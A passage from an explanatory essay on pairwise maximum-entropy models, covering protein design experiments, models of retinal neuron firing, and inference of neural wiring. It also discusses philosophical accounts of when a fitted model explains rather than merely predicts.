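In that experiment, Michael Socolich and colleagues in Rama Ranganathan's laboratory (2005) worked with the WW domain, a short protein module. *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences* (2017) explains the design. Shuffling each column of the natural alignment separately keeps the frequencies at single positions but destroys the correlations, which amounts to sampling from the single-site model. A more elaborate shuffle also preserves the correlations between pairs of columns. *Rediscovering the power of pairwise interactions* proves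 that, in the limit of many sequences and an exact match to these correlations, the second shuffle is the same as sampling from the pairwise maximum-entropy distribution.

None of the 19 random sequences folded, and neither did any of the 43 that kept only the single-site frequencies. Of the 43 sequences that kept the correlations, 12 folded, or 28 per cent, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Protein folding* (2005), while *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences* gives 31 per cent. These sequences were on average 35 per cent identical to the natural ones. Natural sequences folded about twice as often under the same conditions, at 67 per cent, so "sufficient" is too strong in the abstract's statement, reproduced by Proteopedia, that the information about correlated changes is "necessary and sufficient" to specify the fold.

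A much larger experiment used chorismate mutase, an enzyme that bacteria need to make two amino acids. Russ, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2020), in *An evolution-based model for designing chorismate mutase enzymes*, fitted a pairwise model to 1,259 natural sequences of roughly 100 positions. They put artificial genes into bacteria that lacked the enzyme and withheld the two amino acids, so that only bacteria with a working enzyme could grow well.

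| Source of the sequences | Number tested | Number that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Natural enzymes | 1,130 | about 38 per cent |
| Pairwise model | 1,618 | 481 (30 per cent) |
| Single-site model | 326 | 0 |

Russ and colleagues chose the single-site sequences to be as similar to natural enzymes as the pairwise ones were, so similarity to natural enzymes does not explain the difference. Of the artificial enzymes that worked, 46 were less than 65 per cent identical to any natural sequence in the alignment. The five artificial enzymes that the researchers purified catalysed the reaction about as well as natural ones.

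Many of the successful sequences came from a modified version of the fitted distribution, in which Russ and colleagues divided the exponent by a "temperature" T. A T below 1 concentrates probability on the sequences that were already more probable. If one sequence is ten times as probable as another at T = 1, it is about a thousand times as probable at T = 0.33. Sequences drawn at 0.33 and 0.66 did as well as natural ones or slightly better, while those drawn at T = 1 did poorly. Russ and colleagues attribute this partly to regularisation, the adjustments that keep a model with too many parameters from fitting chance features of the data. Regularisation flattens the distribution, and a lower temperature would partly undo that. But if the maximum-entropy distribution correctly represented the biologists' information, they should not have had to distort it to get working enzymes.

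The experiment also gives evidence about the true distribution. The fitted model reproduced the correlations among triplets of positions, although Russ and colleagues had not used them in the fit. This is expected if the distribution of natural sequences lies close to the pairwise family, so that projecting onto that family loses little. Van Nimwegen can say that pair frequencies were nearly enough for design as well as for contacts, but the evidence for this comes from comparing the model with natural sequences.

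The fitting method matters more for designing proteins than for finding contacts. *Benchmarking inverse statistical approaches for protein structure and design* (2016) used simplified model proteins whose folding can be calculated exactly. An accurate pairwise fit generated varied sequences that nearly always folded correctly. A Gaussian approximation failed to reproduce the variety of the natural sequences, even though approximations of this kind predict contacts well. Another common approximation generated sequences that folded anywhere from very well to very poorly.

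### Ten neurons at a time

Nerve cells allow a more direct check, because experimenters can measure the true distribution for a small group of cells. For *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while it viewed films of natural scenes. They divided time into 20-millisecond windows and noted which cells fired in each. A group of ten cells has 1,024 possible firing patterns.

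Although most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated, a model that treated the cells as independent failed badly. It predicted that one pattern would occur once in three years, but the pattern occurred once a minute. The maximum-entropy model that matches each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation needs only 55 numbers for ten cells, and it predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10 per cent.

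To summarise the fit, Schneidman and colleagues compared entropies. Let S₁ be the entropy of the independent model, S₂ that of the pairwise model, and S the true entropy. The fraction of the total correlation that the pairwise model captures is

(S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S)

It was about 90 per cent for groups of ten cells, and similar for guinea-pig retinas and for cortical cells grown in a dish. A model in which each cell responds to the film independently of the others has thousands of parameters but did worse in 232 of 250 groups.

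A score of 90 per cent doesn't show that neurons interact in pairs, because the pairwise fit to the three on-off positions scores 86 per cent on the same measure even though they affect one another only as a trio. Schneidman and colleagues say that their model makes no assumption about mechanism.

*Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems* (Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham, 2008) gives a more general reason for caution. Let N be the number of cells and p the average probability that a cell fires in a window. If N × p is much smaller than 1, the fraction of the correlation that the pairwise model misses is roughly proportional to (N − 2) × p, whatever the true distribution is. The model therefore always appears to fit small groups of rarely firing cells well, because three of them seldom fire together. The retinal cells fired in about 2 per cent of windows, so N × p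 is 0.2 for ten cells and reaches 1 only at 50. A good fit to ten cells is therefore weak evidence that the model would fit the thousands in a whole retina. Shorter windows would improve the apparent fit, but would make it less realistic to treat successive windows as independent.

These results concern the pairwise constraints and don't show whether maximising the entropy was the best way to use them, since many other distributions have the same firing rates and correlations. Ferrari, Obuchi and Mora (2017), in *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity*, tested this by reanalysing the salamander data. For groups of up to eight cells, they randomly generated distributions that match the observed rates and correlations, and measured how far each was from the true distribution. They also averaged the random distributions into a single model, which is always at least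 as accurate as a typical one of them.

In the example of the three positions, the frequencies determine everything except the probability that all three are on, which can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.625. A uniform distribution over this range has a mean of 0.5625, which happens to be exactly right. Maximising the entropy gives 0.543, which is less accurate here.

For the neurons, the maximum-entropy model was usually more accurate. In a random group of seven cells, almost no random model matched its accuracy. The averaged random model was better in a sizeable minority of smaller groups, mostly those with strongly correlated cells, but the maximum-entropy model was better in all 200 groups of eight cells.

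The retinal cells' low firing rate probably accounts for part of this advantage. Suppose three uncorrelated cells each fire in 2 per cent of windows, so that each pair fires together in 0.04 per cent. These rates alone allow all three to fire together in anywhere from 0 to 0.04 per cent of windows. Choosing uniformly from that range gives 0.02 per cent on average, which is 25 times the correct figure of 0.0008 per cent. Maximising the entropy gives the correct figure because it adds no three-way effect beyond what follows from the pairs.

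Ferrari and colleagues conclude that maximising entropy works better for large networks, but they tested only one kind of tissue and groups of no more than eight cells. They also cite earlier simulations in which the constraints were averages of randomly chosen quantities, and maximum entropy was no more accurate than a random choice. But in the retina the constraints were firing rates and pairwise correlations, which are quite informative about how cells behave.

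## When a predictive model explains

The pairwise model of the salamander retina predicts how often ten cells will fire in each possible pattern, but it may not explain those frequencies. A falling barometer likewise predicts a storm without explaining it. Philosophers disagree about what else a model needs to explain something, and there are three main proposals.

### Three standards of explanation

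The philosopher James Woodward holds that a model explains an outcome if it correctly predicts how the outcome would change under an intervention. An intervention sets one variable from outside and affects other things only through that variable. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm, so a model that predicts storms from barometer readings doesn't explain them. A formula that relates a kettle's boiling time to the power of its heating element does explain the boiling time, because doubling the power roughly halves the time.

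Carl Craver and other philosophers of neuroscience hold that a model must describe a mechanism to explain a system. Its variables must correspond to real parts of the system, and the links between variables must represent what those parts do. Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, mention one example, the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulses of a nerve cell. The terms turned out to describe real protein channels that let particular ions through the cell's membrane.

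Strevens's account requires fewer details, because it starts from the causes of an event and removes everything that made no difference to whether it happened. If a brick broke a window, the brick's exact mass does not belong in the explanation, because a slightly lighter brick would also have broken it. Robert Batterman defends a related view of minimal models, which are drastically simplified models of behaviour that many different systems share. He argues that much of the explanation consists in showing why the omitted details don't matter.

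### Three copies of a hidden variable

Suppose a hidden variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three visible variables each copy it, independently, with probability 0.9 and otherwise take the opposite value. The visible variables do not affect one another. Each averages 0.8 when the hidden value is +1 and −0.8 when it is −1, so every pair of visible variables has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

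A statistician who sees only the copies, s₁, s₂ and s₃, might fit a pairwise maximum-entropy model:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃) = exp(J(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃)) / Z

The three copies all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. Each of the two states in which they agree has probability 0.365, and each of the other six has probability 0.045. The exponent is 3J when the copies agree and −J when they don't, so exp(4J) must equal 0.365/0.045, or about 8.1, which makes J about 0.52. With this one parameter, the model gives all eight probabilities exactly, so more data on the copies could not reveal any error in it.

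If the statistician sees that the first copy is +1, she should expect the other two to average 0.64, and she will be right, because the hidden variable is then probably +1 as well. If someone instead forces the first copy to be +1, the average of the other two stays at 0, because forcing the copy does not change the hidden variable. If the couplings were physical interactions, forcing the copy would move that average to 0.64.

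The model therefore fails Woodward's standard despite its perfect fit. It also fails the mechanistic standard because nothing in the system corresponds to the couplings, and it fails Strevens's standard because it leaves out the one variable the correlations depend on. Jaynes could still defend it as a description of what each value implies about the others, because he distinguished logical dependence from physical influence.

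Measuring the hidden variable solves part of the problem. A pairwise model of all four variables has a coupling of 1.10 between the hidden variable and each copy, and none between the copies. Stein and colleagues describe a similar success with simulated chemical reactions. But couplings have no direction. Read physically, the four-variable model implies that forcing the first copy to be +1 will make the hidden variable average 0.8 and the other copies 0.64. To predict the effect correctly, the statistician must also know that the copies depend on the hidden variable and not the other way round.

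### The same formula in a magnet

Consider three atoms that act as tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair contributes −ε to the energy if its spins point the same way and +ε if they don't. In a heat bath at temperature T, the canonical distribution has the same form as the statistician's model, with J = ε/kT. If ε is 0.52kT, nobody could distinguish the undisturbed magnet from the three copies by recording their values.

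The formula predicts the average spins when an experimenter applies a local field to the first spin. If a strong field holds that spin up, the other two exchange energy with the bath until they reach the canonical distribution for a magnet with one spin fixed, and then they average 0.64. A weaker field, which lowers the energy by kT when the first spin points up and raises it by kT when it points down, gives that spin an average of 0.76 and the others 0.49.

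| Action | Three copies | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Observe that the first is +1 | Others average 0.64 | Others average 0.64 |
| Force the first to be +1 | Others average 0 | Others average 0.64 |
| Take the third away | Correlation of the other two stays at 0.64 | Correlation falls to 0.48 |
| Halve the temperature | Does not apply | Correlation rises to 0.94 |

The formula supports these causal claims because ε is part of the magnet's real energy and the bath brings the magnet to the canonical distribution for whatever energy function the experimenter gives it. Neither fact follows from maximising the entropy. Physicists can also measure such interactions without using the correlations, for example from the energy neutrons lose when they disturb the spins in a crystal.

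An Ising model is a system of two-valued spins that interact in pairs. Lynn's *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) shows that if a population of nerve cells were an Ising model, his maximum-entropy method would recover its true interactions, but it is difficult to know whether a population is one.

### Inferring the wiring of nerve cells

The pairwise model of a retina is mathematically identical to an Ising model, in which couplings represent interactions between spins. But Meshulam and Bialek write that there is "no reason to think" the retinal model's couplings correspond to genuine connections. For one thing, the coupling from cell A to cell B always equals the coupling from B to A, whereas a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell acts on another, usually works one way. The couplings are symmetric because the model reproduces correlations within a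 single time window, which have no direction.

Meshulam and Bialek also describe a model of 120 retinal cells that predicts when each cell will fire from the activity of the other 119, without any information about the film the retina is viewing. For the average cell, the predicted and observed firing rates have a correlation of about 0.8. The film is among the causes of the firing, but the model can predict the firing without it because the other cells' activity carries much of the same information, just as two of the copies carry information about the hidden variable.

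In another study they review, researchers used a pairwise model of cells in the prefrontal cortex to calculate how the cells would respond to an imaginary field that pushed them all towards firing. In the calculation, some groups of cells responded much more strongly than independent cells would. In the recordings, the cells in these groups stayed active together for relatively long periods. This is encouraging, but the recordings were of undisturbed activity, and the model of the three copies would also pass a test against such recordings.

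Connectivity inference can go wrong even when every cell is observed. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, tested several methods on simulated networks with known wiring. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they arranged the cells in a ring and made all the connections stronger or weaker without changing their pattern. When the connections were strong, the network produced patterns of activity by itself, and the methods inferred links between cells that were highly correlated but not connected.

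Unlimited data from every cell did not remove the bias. Das and Fiete attribute it to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the statistical model, which they consider inevitable with real systems. They suggest that inference might improve if experimenters intervened to suppress the network's activity enough to push it far from equilibrium. With enough such recordings, simple correlations could give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings.

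Other work shows that inference can succeed under favourable conditions. Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity*, recovered the wiring of a small biological circuit from its spikes (electrical pulses) alone, although methods based on linear models typically fail on that circuit. Donner, Bartram and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble learning and ground-truth validation of synaptic connectivity inferred from spike trains*, compared six methods on simulated networks of 300 cells and on cultured cells whose connections they had checked with electrodes. Accuracy depended on how regular the activity was, the type of connection and the amount of data. A neural network trained on the outputs of all six did better, especially at finding inhibitory connections.

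Unrecorded cells are also less of an obstacle if a model allows for them. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) presents a method that adds stand-ins for these cells. In simulated ring networks, it recovered the connection strengths more accurately than standard methods. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) derives formulas for calculating connections from correlations in networks that meet certain conditions. But *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) finds that, in simulated cultures, inferred connections can change when the network's activity changes and its wiring does not. It warns against using inferred connections as a substitute for the wiring.

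Lynn's own results show that a fitted model can predict well without settling whether it explains. He used maximum entropy to model each of 1,485 cells in a mouse's hippocampus as a weighted sum of inputs from other cells. For the median cell, 214 inputs were enough to account for over 90 per cent of the variability in its activity. The fitted weights resemble real synapses in that few pairs of cells have them, a few are far stronger than the rest, positive and negative ones are equally common, and they differ in the two directions between a pair. However, these similarities hold for the weights as a whole and don't show that any particular weight matches a synapse. Lynn says that the weights may also reflect signals from unobserved cells.

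He also reports that the model's cells can lose nearly 90 per cent of their inputs with little effect, and concludes that the network is robust. His method "removes" a cell by averaging over its activity, which gives the best prediction for someone who cannot see that cell. Destroying the cell might have a different effect. In the three-spin magnet, averaging over the third spin leaves the correlation between the other two at 0.64, but physically removing that spin reduces it to 0.48.

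The best evidence about connections comes from stimulating cells. Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, used light to activate chosen cells in larval zebrafish while recording the others. Testing every cell takes too long and can damage the tissue, so they developed a method to choose the most informative stimulations, partly using passive recordings made beforehand. With one version, 5 per cent of the trials gave a close approximation to the full map.

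Knowing the wiring is not enough either. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, passive recordings leave a model's other parameters hard to determine even with a complete map of the connections, so experiments that disturb the cells are still necessary. But a real map can greatly improve a model. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model built from the measured connections among 64 types of cell in a fruit fly. The researchers didn't know the properties of the individual cells and synapses, so they adjusted these until the model could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. This model comes much closer to the mechanistic standard than a pairwise fit does, because its connections come from measurements of the fly.

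### Causal versions of maximum entropy

Ordinary maximum entropy takes no account of which variables are causes. Dominik Janzing's *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* uses a device to show how this can go wrong. A ball drops into one of three entrances at the top and comes out of one of three exits at the bottom. Entrance 1 branches to exits 2 and 3, while entrances 2 and 3 both lead to exit 1. Maximising the entropy over the four possible paths gives each a probability of 1/4. Entrance 1 then has a probability of 1/2 because it has two paths, as if the exits could influence where the ball goes in.

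Janzing defends a rule he and colleagues proposed in 2006, which maximises the entropy of the cause first and then the entropy of the effect given the cause. Under this rule, each entrance has a probability of 1/3, and the two paths from entrance 1 have 1/6 each.

Equal probabilities for the four paths are sometimes right. Suppose we know nothing about the device, and a friend who watched one ball tells us only that it took one of the four paths. This report makes entrance 1 more likely. If we instead know that the device allows only those four paths, we have learned nothing about where the ball goes in. The constraint is the same in both cases, but the right distribution depends on whether the constraint comes from someone's knowledge of an outcome or from the mechanism that produced it. Jaynes's phrase "whatever is known" does not distinguish the two.

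For the three copies, the causal rule starts with the hidden variable and gives each copy a 0.9 probability of matching it. This produces the same distribution as the four-variable pairwise model, but the rule also specifies the causal order, so we can correctly predict that forcing one copy won't affect the others. The rule takes this order as an input, however. When we don't know the direction, the rule can sometimes provide evidence about it, but the evidence may be weak. For example, a path between entrance 2 and exit 1 has a probability of 1/3 if the ball entered at the top and 1/6 if it entered at the bottom, so seeing that path favours the top by only two to one.

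With more variables, the rule can fail. Janzing considers two variables that are each +1 or −1, have no causal connection and always have a product of 1. Maximising the entropy of the first makes its two values equally likely, and then no distribution for an independent second variable can satisfy the constraint. Independent variables can satisfy it only if both are always +1 or both are always −1, and the constraint does not determine which.

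### Can a false model explain?

Some people object to all explanations based on fitted models with an argument like this:

1. Only something true can explain an event.
2. Fitted maximum-entropy models misdescribe the systems they model.
3. A model that misdescribes a system contains no truth that could explain its behaviour.
4. Fitted maximum-entropy models therefore explain nothing.

The first premise is hard to deny. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, so the explanation was wrong even though it fitted some observations. The second premise is true of proteins and nerve cells, with exceptions such as a magnet whose energy function has the fitted form. The example of the three copies shows that accuracy is not sufficient for explanation, because the fitted distribution is exactly right but does not explain the correlations.

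The third premise is false, as the ideal gas shows. The model treats molecules as points that never attract or hit one another. It explains why halving a gas's volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. The molecules hit each unit of wall area twice as often. Real nitrogen molecules have a size and attract one another, but at room temperature and atmospheric pressure this changes the pressure by only about 0.02 per cent. The false assumptions therefore leave out things that hardly affect the pressure, as Strevens's account allows. The model also meets Woodward's standard, since it correctly predicts what happens when someone compresses the gas.

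The same assumptions rule out other explanations. Without attraction between molecules, the model cannot explain why nitrogen becomes liquid at 77 kelvin. Without collisions, it cannot explain how a gas reaches equilibrium. A false model can explain an outcome only if the outcome does not depend on what the model gets wrong. By this test, the couplings between the three copies do not explain what forcing one copy would do. The artificial enzymes of Russ and colleagues partly support protein couplings, because making a chosen sequence is an intervention, and nearly a third of the sequences worked.

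Some results hold for almost any distribution, so a model can explain them even if its distribution is wrong. Suppose a body has 10,000 independent particles, each with an average energy of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1 unit. In one model, the energies follow an exponential distribution. In another, each particle has an energy of 0 or 2 units with equal probability. Both models predict that the total energy will be within 200 units of 10,000 about 95 per cent of the time. If the true distribution is a third one with the same average and standard deviation, both models are false, but either can explain why the total is so steady, because the explanation depends on the particles' independence, average energy and standard deviation. The models' predictions differ for single particles, however. The exponential model predicts that a particle will have more than 5 units of energy 0.7 per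 cent of the time, whereas the other model rules this out.

The wheel with 38 sectors works the same way, since nearly any smooth distribution of spins makes red come up about half the time. In such cases, a maximum-entropy distribution can give the right answer, but this is not evidence for maximising entropy, because many other distributions would have done as well.

Batterman's best examples come from physics near critical points, such as the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Close to that point, the difference in their densities shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from the critical temperature. The magnetisation of some magnets shrinks with the same power, although magnets and fluids are made of very different parts. Physicists can explain this agreement using the renormalisation group, a method of calculating how a system's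 description changes as one averages over larger and larger blocks. Most differences between the systems disappear in the averaging. An Ising model can therefore explain how a fluid behaves near its critical point, even though the fluid contains no spins.

Meshulam and Bialek hope that something similar explains why simple models work for nerve cells. In simulations they cite, about 20 cells interacted only in threes or fours, yet pairwise models were usually good approximations, both when correlations were weak and when interactions were strong and dense. Like the findings of Roudi and colleagues on small groups, these simulations help explain why a pairwise model can predict well even if the cells don't interact in pairs. For larger populations, researchers have averaged over groups of cells and found regularities like those near critical points. Meshulam and Bialek consider it an open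 question whether these regularities could arise in some other way.
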